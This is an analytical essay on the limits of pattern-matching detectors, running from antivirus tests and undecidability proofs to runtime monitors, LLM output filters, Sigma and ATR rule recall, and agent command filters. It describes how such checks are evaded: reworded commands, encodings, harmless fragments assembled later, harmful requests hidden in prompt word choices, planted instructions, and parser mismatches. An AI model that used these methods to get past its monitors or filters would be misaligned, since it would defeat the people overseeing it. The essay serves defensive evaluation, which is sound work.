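Companies often buy endpoint detection and response products, which also record what happens on each computer so that analysts can investigate. AV-Comparatives' *Business Security Test March-April 2026* (2026) covered 16 business products, including ones from CrowdStrike and Elastic, two well-known makers of endpoint detection and response products. The 16 products stopped between 95.5% and 100% of 200 live cases, such as malicious web addresses, and between 96% and 100% of 1,000 recent malware files. CrowdStrike scored 98.5% on the live cases and 99.7% on the malware files.

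Elastic scored 100% on both, but it also raised between 31 and 65 false alarms on uncommon and non-business software. Bitdefender scored 100% and 99.5% and raised at most five. None of the 16 products flagged any common business software. A company that writes its own programs would want to look at the false alarms on uncommon software before the results for common business software.

The vendors had chosen the settings, and CrowdStrike's were the most aggressive available. Some business products ship with all protection switched off, so a customer who never changes the settings may get very different results. AV-Comparatives' *Independent Testing Shows Which Business Security Products Actually Hold Up When It* (2026) reported that, after two more months and another 200 cases, Kaspersky, Bitdefender and Elastic shared the best rate of 99.8%, or one miss in 400.

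The institute has a separate test for business products that follows an attack through several stages to see where the product steps in. Results were less uniform in this test, with 11 of 14 products passing in September, according to AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026).

AV-Comparatives' *Advanced Threat Protection Test 2025* (2025) covered targeted attacks, which the 10,000-sample test did not include. The testers built 15 attacks by hand, using programs designed to evade signatures, and tried to gain remote control of a fully updated computer. Of the eight consumer products tested, Bitdefender and ESET stopped all 15 attacks, five others stopped 13, and Avira stopped 12. None of the products achieved its result by also blocking harmless scripts or email attachments.

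These are good results for attacks that no vendor had seen, but they cover only vendors that chose to be tested. Every other vendor in AV-Comparatives' consumer series opted out beforehand. The institute gives an award for stopping as few as five of the 15 attacks, because in its experience many consumer products offer no effective protection against attacks like these. With so few attacks, each one changes a product's score by almost seven percentage points.

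Perhaps more surprisingly, Bitdefender stopped 13 of the attacks before they ran, so a purpose-built program can still have recognisable traits on disk. Kaspersky caught four only after they had begun to act.

### Why the figures do not share a scale

Differences between the tests could account for most of the rise from 59.6% for the average engine on a week's malware in 2007 to 99.79% for the average product in 2026. In 2007 the vendors had had at most a week to deal with the samples, and in the frozen tests they had no time at all. In 2026 AV-Comparatives stopped collecting samples at the beginning of February and tested fully updated products at the beginning of March, which gave every vendor about a month. By the McAfee measurement, a month would have been too short for many samples in 2007, but it is a long time for a product that updates hourly.

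Detection rates also depend on how widespread the malware is. The 2026 samples were meant to be prevalent, and a file that infects thousands of computers soon reaches every vendor. In a factsheet on another of its tests, AV-Comparatives (2026) warns that a score of 100% means only that the product blocked all the widespread samples used in that test. Other collections mix old and new malware. Selinger (2026), in *16 security solutions for Windows 11 clients in companies*, describes an AV-TEST laboratory test with nearly 25,000 samples, some of them brand new. A single detection rate for such a mixture cannot show how well the product detected the new samples.

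Since 2026, AV-Comparatives has made its test harder by removing some of the samples that every product detects, starting with the oldest. But test collections contain only samples that somebody has already recognised as malware, so recall on them is probably higher than recall on all malware in circulation.

An average over the 20 products counts some engines several times, because ten of them shared three engines. Avast, AVG and Norton share an engine and had identical scores in March 2026, including nine false alarms each. False-alarm counts are also hard to compare across years, because the collection of clean files used in the test can change in size. Without knowing that size, we cannot convert the counts into false-positive rates.

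Comparisons within a single test are much safer than comparisons between tests. In 2007, the same engines did worse on newer samples. In 2012 and again in 2026, the same products caught more when the testers let the malware run. These results support a layered defence fairly strongly. They are weaker evidence of how far to trust any one layer, and they don't show how a layer would perform against an opponent who reacts to it.

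### An attacker who tries again

Malware samples in a test collection don't change. When a product blocks one, the testers count the block as a success and go on to the next sample. An adaptive adversary would modify the blocked file and try again, as the Russian espionage group's agents did.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Suppose a scanner catches a share *r* of samples, and suppose that each new version of an attack has the same chance of being caught, whatever happened to the earlier ones. The chance that at least one of *n* versions gets through is then

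1 − *r*<sup>*n*</sup>

Offline scanning had an average detection rate of 91.2% in March 2026, which gives an attacker a better than even chance of getting past it by the eighth version. The whole product averaged 99.79%, so the attacker would need 330 versions for the same chance. Producing that many would once have been a lot of work, but it is less of an obstacle when an agent does the rewriting.

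Real attempts are not independent, which can help either side. If a product recognises something that every version has in common, such as the way the malware steals passwords, the 330th version will fail just like the first. But an attacker who works out which feature triggered the detection may get past the product with the second version. Two products with the same score on a fixed collection could therefore differ greatly in how long they withstand an attacker who keeps changing the malware.

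Cloud detection keeps attackers from adapting quickly, according to AV-Comparatives. Defenders can also recheck files they let through earlier. The service that Oberheide and colleagues built kept a copy of every file and could rescan the whole archive after each signature update, so it might later detect malware it had missed. The malware might already have caused damage, but the operators would at least know which computers to clean.

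The 15 targeted attacks come closest to a test against an adaptive adversary, since people who knew how security products work designed them to get through. But every product faced the same 15, and nobody reworked a failed attack for another attempt. An adaptive test would give skilled attackers a copy of the product, a goal and a fixed amount of time, then report how often they succeeded and how many attempts they needed. The results would depend on the attackers' skill, so they would be harder to repeat and harder to use for ranking products.

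Published scores for agent rules, like those for antivirus products, come mostly from fixed collections of samples. These scores can be more informative about incidental evasion, but only if the collection resembles what agents write. Prompts written by attackers may not resemble it.

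## Can a finite list of patterns cover every way of doing the same thing?

Take the request "Please book half an hour with Priya on Thursday at 2pm to review the budget", and give the writer five options at each of six points:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Opening | Please / Could you / Can you / Would you / I need you to |
| Verb | book / schedule / arrange / set up / organise |
| Length | half an hour / 30 minutes / a half-hour meeting / a 30-minute meeting / a half-hour slot |
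| Day | on Thursday / this Thursday / on 10 December / on the 10th / on Thursday the 10th |
| Time | at 2pm / at two / at 14:00 / at two o'clock / at two in the afternoon |
| Purpose | to review the budget / to go over the budget / to discuss the budget / about the budget / for a budget review |

The six choices are independent, so there are 5<sup>6</sup> = 15,625 possible sentences, all requests for the same calendar entry. A seventh choice with five options would raise the total to 78,125.

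A rule that listed whole sentences would need 15,625 entries. A regular expression needs only the 30 phrases in the table, arranged as five alternatives in each of six positions, to match every sentence. Antivirus vendors did much the same with oligomorphic viruses. One short expression can even match an infinite set, such as every whole number written in digits. So being finite does not by itself prevent a list of patterns from covering every variant.

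A rule misses sentences that use options its author did not think of. If people really use six options at each point, there are 46,656 sentences, and the 30-phrase pattern matches only a third of them. The author could loosen the pattern to match any sentence that mentions both Priya and the budget, but it would then catch "Tell Priya the budget meeting is off" as well as every version of the request. A pattern that matches all text would catch every form of every request, so the difficulty is in matching all the forms of one action and little else.

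However the worker words the meeting request, the agent has to turn it into a tool call with the guests' addresses in one field. A rule that checks this field for outside addresses therefore works for all 15,625 sentences and for wordings nobody has listed, as long as the calendar tool offers no other way to add a guest.

A command-line tool's argument can be a program, and a program can compute a piece of text instead of containing it, so a pattern that searches for the text can miss it. For example, 13 − 1, 14 − 2, 15 − 3 and so on all equal 12, but no finite list of ordinary regular expressions matches every subtraction that equals 12 without also matching some that don't. A checker can get them all right by doing the subtraction. To do the same for a program, it would have to work out what the program does, and computer scientists have proved that no checker can always do that.

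### Three proofs about viruses

Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defined a virus by its ability to infect, which means altering other programs so that they carry a copy of the virus, though not necessarily an exact one. No program can identify every virus without error, and Cohen's argument for this is short:

1. Suppose there is a perfect detector. Given any program, it always finishes, and it returns "yes" if the program is a virus and "no" if it is not.
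2. Somebody writes a new program that runs the detector on the new program's own code. On a "no", the program infects another file. On a "yes", it does nothing.
3. A "yes" is therefore wrong, because the program infects nothing. A "no" is also wrong, because the program infects a file.
4. The detector cannot be right about this program, so it is not perfect after all.

Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable, meaning that no procedure gives the correct answer in every case. The argument assumes that the new program can include a copy of the detector, and that a perfect detector must answer for every program, with no false positives or false negatives. It applies to any detector that is a program, whether a signature scanner, an emulator or a language model.

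Selçuk, Orhan and Batur report in *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis* that Franz Steinparz noticed a small gap in Cohen's original argument. If the detector is a virus, a program that runs it is also a virus, so the detector is correct to answer "yes". Cohen later gave a more formal proof based on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that this problem is undecidable.

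Cohen applied the same argument to whether two versions of a program do the same thing, a question that matters more for signatures. Each version runs the supposed detector on the pair. The versions print different numbers if the detector reports that they are equivalent and behave identically if it reports that they differ, so its answer is always wrong. Therefore, even a defender who has fully analysed one version of an attack has no method that will always recognise the next.

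Cohen's argument produces a different virus to defeat each detector, and a vendor could respond by adding a signature for that virus. Chess and White (2000), in *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, described a single virus that no detector gets right, even if the detector's designer has a sample and understands it completely. The virus runs a subroutine on its own code and spreads only if the subroutine returns "false". As it spreads, it replaces the subroutine in the new copy with a random program, so for any detector, one possible copy has that detector as its subroutine. If the detector flags this copy, the copy never spreads, so it isn't a virus and the alert is a false alarm. If the detector doesn't flag it, the copy spreads, and the detector has missed a virus.

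The virus needs an unlimited supply of random bits, although Chess and White also give a version that counts through all possible programs instead. Their result holds even if the detector is allowed to confuse this virus with others. They expected little practical effect, because nobody would object if a scanner flagged the copy that never spreads, which is nearly identical to copies that do. They thought the main use of Cohen's theorem was to dismiss, without further study, any claim to detect all viruses "known and unknown".

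Both proofs concern idealised computers with unlimited memory. On a real machine, a detector could in principle check every possibility. *Reliable Identification of Bounded-Length Viruses Is NP-Complete* (Spinellis, 2003) shows how long that might take. The proof relies on satisfiability, the problem of whether some setting of true-or-false variables makes a logical formula true. Six variables have 64 possible settings, and fifty have about 10<sup>15</sup>.

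Spinellis's virus carries a formula, a counter and a flag. Each new copy tries the setting of the formula's variables that the counter gives in binary, sets the flag if the formula is true, and adds one to the counter. In a small example with two variables, the third setting makes the formula true, so every copy from then on carries the flag. A program with the flag set and the counter at its end is a descendant of the original virus only if some setting made the formula true. A detector that could always tell quickly and correctly whether such a program is a descendant would therefore also solve satisfiability quickly. Satisfiability is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would yield fast methods for a huge class of other problems. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

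As Spinellis admits, the virus is easy to catch in practice. A scanner can report any file that contains this formula and this copying routine, whatever the values of the flag and the counter. The scan takes time proportional to the length of the file. It will wrongly report some programs that the virus could never have produced, but nobody is likely to have those on a computer.

Spinellis was more worried that metamorphic viruses would leave scanners with only very short patterns to look for. A scanner searching for a four-byte pattern on an 18-gigabyte disk full of music should expect around four false matches, because there are about 4.3 billion such patterns and 18 billion places where one could occur by chance.

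### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor that checks each step as a program runs does not need to predict everything the program might do. Schneider asked in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) what such a monitor can achieve if it sees only the past steps and the next one, and can respond only by stopping the program.

The answer is that it can enforce safety properties and no others. A safety property forbids some bad event, and a run that breaks it does so at a definite point, after which nothing can repair the damage. If Γ is the set of permitted runs, then any run σ outside Γ has an opening stretch, its first *i* steps, that no continuation τ can bring back inside:

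σ ∉ Γ ⇒ ∃*i* ∀τ: σ[..*i*]τ ∉ Γ

Suppose the office wants its agent to send no email after reading the salary file. This rule, adapted from one of Schneider's examples, is a safety property. The monitor only has to record whether the agent has read the file. If the agent has read it, the monitor blocks the next email.

Suppose the agent sells tickets, and the policy is that every customer who pays eventually gets one. A monitor that can only stop the agent cannot enforce this policy. If the agent has charged a customer and made ten more tool calls without sending the ticket, it could still send the ticket on the eleventh. The monitor can never establish a violation, and stopping the agent before it sends the ticket would guarantee that the ticket never arrives.

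Adding a deadline turns this requirement into a safety property, but it may not help much. If the agent must send the ticket within ten calls, the monitor can stop it just before the tenth. The agent then hasn't broken the policy, but the customer still has no ticket. If the deadline is ten seconds, the monitor cannot enforce it, because time keeps passing even after the monitor stops the agent.

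Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) proved in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* that a monitor can enforce more policies if it can also suppress a program's actions or insert its own. An agent's runtime is well placed to do this because the agent's calls take effect only when the runtime carries them out. The runtime could hold back the charge until the agent asks to send the ticket, and then carry out both. The agent would need to know that the payment was pending, or it might try to charge the customer again.

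Other policies concern how different possible runs compare. An agent's emails reveal something about salaries if different salaries would have led to different emails, but a monitor has data only on the run that happened. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as no email after the agent reads the salary file, but this also blocks harmless messages.

Many rules for agents check each call separately and keep no record of earlier ones, so they use less information than Schneider's monitor. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a planted instruction can lead an agent through a harmful series of calls that each look ordinary. Reading the salary file may be fine, and so may sending an email, but an agent that does both can leak the salaries. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that even the guarantees of more elaborate runtime monitors extend only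 one or a few steps ahead.

Schneider also warned that the email policy works only if the monitor recognises every way of sending a message, so whoever writes the policy has to find them all, including any obscure ones. *Tether* (2026), which describes a policy engine for agents, gives an example policy that forbids an agent to upload a file copied from a particular spreadsheet unless the agent has rewritten the file since. The monitor can track where each file came from if the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files. But if the agent uses a general command-line tool, the monitor sees each event as just a string of text, and the policy only approximates what its author meant. Remembering earlier events does not help the monitor if it cannot tell from the string that a file was copied.

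### Filters for language models

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies the theory of undecidable problems to filters that judge a model's text by its meaning. Models read and write programs, so a filter may have to judge what a program would do. Rice's theorem (1953) generalises Turing's result. It shows that if a question about what programs compute has different answers for different programs, no procedure can answer it correctly for every program. The theorem strictly applies only to machines with unlimited memory, so the paper adds a second result for outputs of limited length.

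This result assumes that a user can describe any reversible code and that the model will write its answer in it. It also treats an encoded answer as forbidden if the plain version is forbidden and the user can decode it. The filter checks the output without access to the user's codes. Any output, however innocent it looks, could be an encoded forbidden answer, so the filter must block everything or nothing.

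The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends mostly on how "forbidden" is defined. A weather report is not dangerous just because somebody could invent a code that turns it into a recipe for poison. Somebody has to choose the code and get the model to use it, often through instructions in the prompt. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the strict result does not cover a filter that checks the prompt as well as the output. Their assumption about the model's abilities is easier to meet now than in 2023, when models often made arithmetic mistakes, because an agent can run code to do the encoding exactly.

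They also describe how a user can obtain harmless parts in separate conversations and assemble them into something the filter would have blocked. No single part breaks a rule, and the filter never checks the assembled result. They note that a tool receiving a model's outputs might combine them in the same way.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to prove that for some models no efficient prompt filter exists. The proof depends on time-lock puzzles, which let a sender lock a message quickly so that others can open it only after a long calculation. In one kind, the solver must square a number repeatedly, each time keeping the remainder after division by a large number *n*. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra computers do not speed it up. The sender can take a shortcut by using the two prime numbers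 that multiply to make *n*, which the solver doesn't know.

In the proof, an adversary locks a harmful request in a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the arbitrary choices behind an ordinary prompt. Each of the 15,625 meeting requests reflects six such choices, enough to carry nearly 14 bits of hidden information in an ordinary-looking sentence. A longer prompt can carry more. The model recovers the puzzle from those choices, solves it and follows the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model does too little computation to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. The theorem covers pattern rules because they are among the fastest filters.

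The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe and that there are many innocent prompts to imitate. It also needs a model that looks for hidden puzzles and follows the instructions it finds in them. Ball and colleagues construct such a model and concede that it may be contrived, but they reply that flaws that once seemed artificial have led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. That justifies caution, particularly for anyone running a model from a supplier they don't trust, but it isn't evidence that ordinary models behave this way. Their conclusion that no external filter can make AI safe is much broader than the theorem, which covers models built to defeat a filter.

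Ball and colleagues also prove a result about filtering outputs, which holds even for filters that run longer than the model. It applies where harm is hard to recognise. They point out that a filter is trivial to build when anyone can easily tell that an output is harmful. Some harmful tool calls, such as one that deletes the whole calendar, are easy to recognise whatever the prompt contained. But for many calls, such as a payment, the harm depends on whether the user wanted it.

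### Detection that is good enough

These proofs rule out a guarantee for every possible case, but they don't give a detection rate for the cases that occur. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, writes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and recommends aiming for solutions that work well in practice. Chess and White had already suggested that this might mean catching every working copy of a virus, and preferably some minor variants, while raising false alarms on very few of the innocent programs that people actually have.

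Selçuk and colleagues describe a tool from 2005 that came close to full coverage of some malware, although the general problem it tackled is undecidable. It compared programs with templates of malicious behaviour, such as a loop that decrypts code, and allowed for instructions in a different order or form. It caught all 14 variants of two families of email worm but missed a third family because the prototype could not handle some calls to a software library. It raised no false alarms on harmless programs, though it could not analyse about 2% of them.

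The tool returned either "yes" or "don't know". The proofs rule out a detector that always gives a correct "yes" or "no", but they allow one that sometimes declines to answer. Agent runtimes can already decline by referring a call to a person, and how useful that is depends on how often they need to do it.

Lists of patterns fail for simple reasons long before they reach the limits in the undecidability proofs. An agent doing ordinary work has no reason to write a program that consults its own detector, so incidental evasion has little to do with undecidability and much more to do with phrases missing from the list. An adversary seldom needs such a program either. Cohen gave the example of a virus that writes a marker on the first line of each file it infects. A scanner that looks for the marker stops this virus but misses one with a slightly different marker.

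Defenders can avoid the limits altogether by restricting what a system can do. Cohen pointed out that if users can only display files, a virus cannot spread, because nothing can modify a program. That could suit some mail systems and databases, but nobody could develop software on such a machine. Glukhov and colleagues similarly suggest letting a language model choose only from a small set of approved sentences with blanks for names and dates. The designer can check every sentence in advance, but the model becomes much less useful.

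The calendar tool already works somewhat like this. An agent can put any values in the tool's five arguments, but it can only create an event and invite people to it. If all of an agent's tools are that narrow, the rules don't need to determine what an arbitrary program would do. But a coding agent is of little use unless it can run programs.

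## How well do pattern rules catch commands, prompts and tool calls?

Deciding whether to rely on a particular set of rules takes testing, since knowing that no detector can be perfect doesn't help much. The test is to take rules that people actually use, write the same harmful action in other ways and count how many versions get through. Researchers have done this thoroughly for commands, less evenly for prompts and still very little for tool calls, which matter most for an agent.

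### Sigma rules for Windows commands

Sigma rules are used to search security logs. *You Cannot Escape Me* (Uetz, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) tested how many of these rules an intruder could evade by writing a command slightly differently.

The study covered all 292 rules in the public collection on 4 February 2021 that deal with programs starting on Windows, about 41% of the collection. When a program starts, Windows can record its location, the program that launched it and the full command line, which is the text of the command that started it. In these rules, 45% of the search terms apply to the command line. The rules therefore do much the same job as a coding agent's command rules, except that they raise an alert after a program has started instead of blocking it beforehand.

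The researchers tested each rule by hand. They read any threat reports it cited, tried to run the malicious command on a Windows 10 machine and checked whether the rule triggered. They then looked for another command line that did exactly the same thing without triggering the rule, and checked that it didn't trigger any other Sigma rule. The new command lines differed slightly from the originals in wording, order or encoding.

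| Result | Rules | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully evadable | 110 | 38% |
| Partly evadable | 19 | 7% |
| Unresolved | 51 | 17% |
| Broken | 12 | 4% |
| No evasion found | 100 | 34% |

A rule is partly evadable if it lists several alternatives and the researchers evaded at least one of them but not all. In the unresolved cases, evasion looked possible, but the researchers could not confirm it because they lacked the software (mostly malware) or because it would have taken too much work. The broken rules failed to detect what they were written to detect, even without evasion.

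At least 44% of the rules are evadable. If all the unresolved rules turned out to be evadable too, the share would be 62%.

The 44% figure doesn't measure how many attacks go unnoticed. Uetz and colleagues found no reliable data on how often anyone evades these rules in practice. An intruder usually runs many commands, and one alert may be enough to start an investigation. But a careful intruder can test commands against the public rules beforehand, and even a careless one may evade a rule by accident.

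The researchers sent Sigma's maintainers corrections for the broken rules that were still in use, and the maintainers repaired four of them in response. The researchers saw no comparable fix for the other 129, because they think nobody can write patterns for every variation. That is probably right for the collection as a whole, but the study did not test it. The study showed that each of these rules misses at least one variant, but did not measure how many a more careful rule would still miss. When a command has only a few possible orders, for example, one pattern can cover them all.

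The denylists that people write for coding agents have a similar weakness. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) examined 1,709 published lists and found that, depending on the file operation, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists meant to block it still left some way to perform it. Closing the gap for file reading would take 217 more entries on average.

### A detector that learns from the rules

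Uetz and colleagues built a detector called AMIDES (Adaptive Misuse Detection System) instead of adding patterns. A command that evades a rule usually still looks much like one that triggers it, and an analyst who sees the two side by side can often spot the connection at once. AMIDES therefore estimates whether a new command looks more like the rules or more like the organisation's normal activity.

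Training works as follows:

1. AMIDES takes the command lines from a few weeks of normal events, removes certain punctuation, splits the text into words and drops long numbers and other strings that are probably just identifiers.
2. It does the same with the search terms in the rules.
3. It gives each word a weight that depends on how rare the word is.
4. A standard machine-learning method, the support vector machine, finds the boundary that best separates the rules from the normal commands.
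5. AMIDES sets the threshold for an alert just above the score of the normal command that looked most like a rule.

In its simplest form, the weight in the third step is

*f* × log(*N* / *n*)

where *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the command, *N* is the number of commands and *n* is the number of commands that contain the word. With natural logarithms and a million commands, a word that occurs once in half of them gets a weight of about 0.7, and a word found in only ten gets about 11.5. An unusual word from a rule can therefore stand out even in a long command full of ordinary ones.

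AMIDES is a form of heuristic detection that takes its attack examples from the rules, which a large community already maintains. A classifier normally needs a large collection of real attacks, which is hard to build and soon out of date. AMIDES's classifier performed about equally well when the researchers trained it on 461 actual attack commands instead. The original rules keep running alongside AMIDES, so the organisation loses none of their alerts.

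The researchers used four weeks of data from an enterprise with more than 50,000 users. They trained AMIDES on the first two weeks, then tested it on the 74.4 million events from the last two weeks and 512 evasions they had written for the Sigma rules. AMIDES caught 358 of the evasions, or 70%, and raised no false alerts.

Zero false alerts in 74.4 million events is impressive, but the computers were unusually uniform. They ran a remote-controlled browser system and related applications such as document viewers, with only 266 different program names in four weeks. A software developer's computer, or one on which a coding agent writes and runs its own scripts, would presumably produce much more varied commands, which would make it harder to tell an evasion from a normal command that nobody had run before.

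The 70% may also be too high. Uetz and colleagues designed AMIDES and also wrote the evasions, and they used what they learned from writing them to decide how to clean the text. Nobody then rewrote the evasions to get past AMIDES itself. Uetz and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could try to make a malicious command resemble normal activity, but they expect this to be difficult because the attacker has only one attempt before an alert goes off. That protection would be weaker in an agent runtime that returns each refusal to the model and lets it try again.

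False alarms rise quickly as AMIDES catches more evasions. At a lower threshold, it would have caught 75% of them, but only about one alert in ten would have been correct. It would have caught 26 more evasions and raised about 3,500 false alarms in two weeks, or 250 a day. Few organisations face 512 evasions in two weeks. An organisation that faced only five would get the same number of false alarms, and about one alert in a thousand would be correct.

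AMIDES keeps one of the main advantages of signatures, an explanation with each alert. For each suspected evasion, it lists the ten rules that the command most resembles. The evaded rule came first for 63% of the detected evasions and was in the list for 95%. AMIDES is also fast enough for ordinary use. On one large server, it processed about 156,000 events a second, while the enterprise produced at most 473 a second.

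It extends each rule to nearby variants, so it can find an attack only if someone has already written a rule for a similar one.

### Agent Threat Rules on prompts

ATR's rules are mainly for text that a model reads. The project publishes their recall separately for each test set. The table shows the main results, measured on 23 May 2026, from the documentation on Socket.

| Test set | Contents | Texts | Recall |
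|---|---|---|---|
| garak, in-the-wild jailbreaks | Jailbreaks collected from actual use | 650 | 98.0% |
| HackAPrompt | Entries to a prompt-hacking competition | 4,780 | 66.0% |
| PINT | Varied prompt attacks | 850 | 63.2% |
| garak, all 23 families | Many kinds of attack, some outside the rules' scope | 3,475 | 38.5% |
| JailbreakBench | Plain harmful requests | 100 | 5.0% |
| HarmBench | Plain harmful requests | 400 | 2.5% |
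| AdvBench | Plain harmful requests | 520 | 1.3% |
| PromptBench | Paraphrased attacks | 3,280 | 0.0% |
| PromptInject | Paraphrased attacks | 1,080 | 0.0% |

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model ignore its safety training, and garak is a tool from the chip company Nvidia that tests models with known attacks. ATR's rules are meant to catch text like the in-the-wild jailbreaks. Several of ATR's categories list attacks by garak's names for them, so ATR's developers probably had garak's prompts in mind when they wrote some of the rules. A score of 98% shows that the rules work on familiar attacks, but it is a poor guide to how they would do on unfamiliar ones.

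The result for all of garak is much lower, partly because it includes attacks, such as some that rely on unusual characters or encodings, that ATR deliberately leaves to other defences. If the full set contains the 650 in-the-wild jailbreaks, the rules caught only about a quarter of the rest. Socket's page explains the difference between the two garak results, but the package's one-line description doesn't. In June 2026, when the collection had 464 rules, the listing on the security site Snyk still advertised "98% recall on NVIDIA garak" without mentioning that the figure was for the narrower set.

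AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench test whether a model refuses harmful requests, such as how to make a bomb, written in ordinary language. These requests don't try to override the model's instructions, so a rule against prompt injection has nothing to match. ATR caught 7 of 520 requests in AdvBench, 10 of 400 in HarmBench and 5 of 100 in JailbreakBench. It would be unfair to count these misses as failures to detect prompt injection, but anyone who wants to block harmful requests needs another defence.

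The zeros for PromptBench and PromptInject are more damaging. According to the project, more than 400 rules caught none of the 4,360 adversarial paraphrases in these sets. Researchers often generate such sets from a few templates, so the misses probably represent far fewer separate gaps, though an attacker needs only one gap to get past the rules.

On Socket's page, ATR reports 99.1% recall on 4,957 records from Anthropic in which people tried to get a chat assistant to produce harmful text. This is hard to reconcile with the result on AdvBench, where the rules caught almost nothing, because many such attempts are plain requests much like those in AdvBench. The documentation does not explain the difference. The rules may be reacting to the format of the records instead of the requests in them. Until somebody checks, this result is not good evidence that the rules detect harmful intent.

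Results on PINT give a rough idea of how much adding rules helps. In April 2026, when ATR's home page listed 100 rules, its research page reported a recall of 61.2%. ATR attributed the misses to paraphrases and attacks in other languages. By late May the collection had more than 400 rules and recall had risen to 63.2%, which means it caught at most about 17 more of the 850 texts. This was not a controlled comparison, and many of the new rules cover product-specific flaws that PINT does not test. But the small gain is consistent with results for antivirus engines, where adding a tenth engine to the first nine improved detection very little.

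ATR has also done well on skill files. Its rules flagged 1.35% of 96,096 files from public collections, or about 1,300, and the project confirmed 751 of those as malicious. Precision was therefore at least 58%, since some of the unconfirmed files may also have been malicious. Nobody examined the roughly 95,000 files that the rules did not flag, so recall is unknown. The scan does show that simple patterns can find a lot of malicious material when attackers disguise it poorly or not at all.

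On an internal set of 498 labelled skill files, ATR reports 100% recall, 97% precision and a false-positive rate of 0.2%. These figures imply one false alarm and only about 32 malicious files. Catching all of them is a good result, but recall measured on about 32 files is much more subject to chance than recall measured on 498.

### From prompts to tool calls

In use, the same patterns may check much more than prompts. A plugin for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) applies ATR to the user's message, the full request sent to the model and every tool call. If a rule matches, the plugin stops the run or blocks the call. Almost none of the published recall figures apply to tool calls.

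A planted instruction and the tool call it leads to can have little text in common. The instruction may be a long paragraph full of phrases that match a rule, while the resulting call is a two-line email to an ordinary-looking address. A rule set might catch 98% of such paragraphs and none of the emails. A missed paragraph, however, does no harm if the model ignores it or another rule blocks the email. Recall on prompts therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of harmful actions the rules would prevent.

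There is direct evidence that detectors' scores on ordinary text do not carry over to the text agents handle. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) retested prompt-injection detectors and measured how often they flagged harmless material. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of the harmless tool results in AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks, and 66.9% of those in τ-bench, another such set. Stopping at each alert would have halted 69.1% of the AgentDojo tasks. A detector from Horizon-Labs flagged 0.0% of the AgentDojo results and 0.7% of the τ-bench results.

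The detectors that raised many false alarms on one set of agent tasks tended to do so on the other, but their results on ordinary text didn't predict their false alarms on either set. The experiment measured false alarms on tool outputs, not recall on tool calls, so it doesn't show how well pattern rules perform on tool calls. It does suggest that finding out requires testing them on tool calls.

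Antivirus testers have come to a similar view. In June 2026, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body, published a draft of its *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products*, which covers products that protect agents. The guidelines concentrate on tests in which the tester can observe the agent's chain of actions, and exclude tests that only measure whether a model resists jailbreaks.

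*AgentTrust* (2026) is one of the few studies to test patterns on tool use. It compares a system that checks an agent's proposed actions with simpler methods on 300 scenarios. One of those methods, a list of 50 regular expressions for well-known dangerous commands, gave the correct verdict in 49.3% of the scenarios. It raised no false alarms but missed 88.4% of the dangerous actions. Its accuracy was much higher than its recall because every harmless action it left unflagged counted as a correct verdict.

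AgentTrust's own, much fuller rule set was correct 95.0% of the time without help from a language model, so rules for tool calls can evidently do much better than the list of 50 patterns. But AgentTrust's developers wrote both the rules and the scenarios, and they included the short list only as a lower bound. The 95.0% is therefore more comparable to ATR's 89.4% on its own internal test set than to ATR's scores on outside test sets. Nobody seems to have tested AgentTrust's rules on tool calls that an outsider had reworded.

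### When the checker and the shell read a command differently

Log rules have one advantage over the filter in front of an agent's command line: they check what the operating system recorded as the program started, after the shell (the program that interprets typed commands) had interpreted the command. The filter checks the text before the shell interprets it. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) summarises a survey by the security firm Adversa AI, which found that in some agents the shell interprets a command differently from the filter.

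With a mismatch, the filter may let through an action that is already on its block list, because it does not recognise the action in the text. A missing pattern is a different problem, since a Sigma rule that misses a variant can catch it once somebody adds that variant.

It helps to write this down. Let *s* be the text of a command, *C*(*s*) the action that the checker takes it to describe, and *E*(*s*) the action that the shell actually carries out. If *H* is the set of actions that the operator wants to block, the filter wrongly allows every text in the set

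*M* = { *s* : *E*(*s*) ∈ *H* and *C*(*s*) ∉ *H* }

Adding actions to *H* does not shrink *M*, since the checker can also misread the texts that lead to the new actions. The author can also add a pattern for a particular text in *M* after somebody has found it. That removes the text, or a group of similar ones, but a longer list does not change the different rules by which the two programs interpret commands, and those rules determine what else is in *M*. Very broad patterns would eventually cover *M*, but they would also block many harmless commands that look similar.

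Vendors of security gateways, which decide which requests may enter a network, have already fixed flaws one at a time without preventing new ones of the same kind. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) describes a series of these flaws in different vendors' products over several years. In some of them, two components disagreed about the structure of a web address, so the gateway's decision did not match the policy.

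The fix is to make *C* and *E* agree, for instance by having the checker first convert the command to the form the shell will use. For simple formats, we can prove that two programs agree. *Certified Splitting* (2026) gives a procedure for doing this with programs that use regular expressions to divide text into units such as words and numbers. The procedure determines whether two sets of expressions ever divide the same text differently, and produces an example if they do. Testing a finite number of texts can't guarantee that the two sets agree, because they might differ on a text that wasn't tested.

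Shell commands are much harder to match than these formats, partly because how a shell interprets a command can depend on the computer's current state. Proofs of this kind also tend to restrict what a rule can express. The access-control system in *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* reads each request in one forward pass. This makes the system possible to verify but rules out wildcards in addresses, and many people who write agent rules rely on wildcards.

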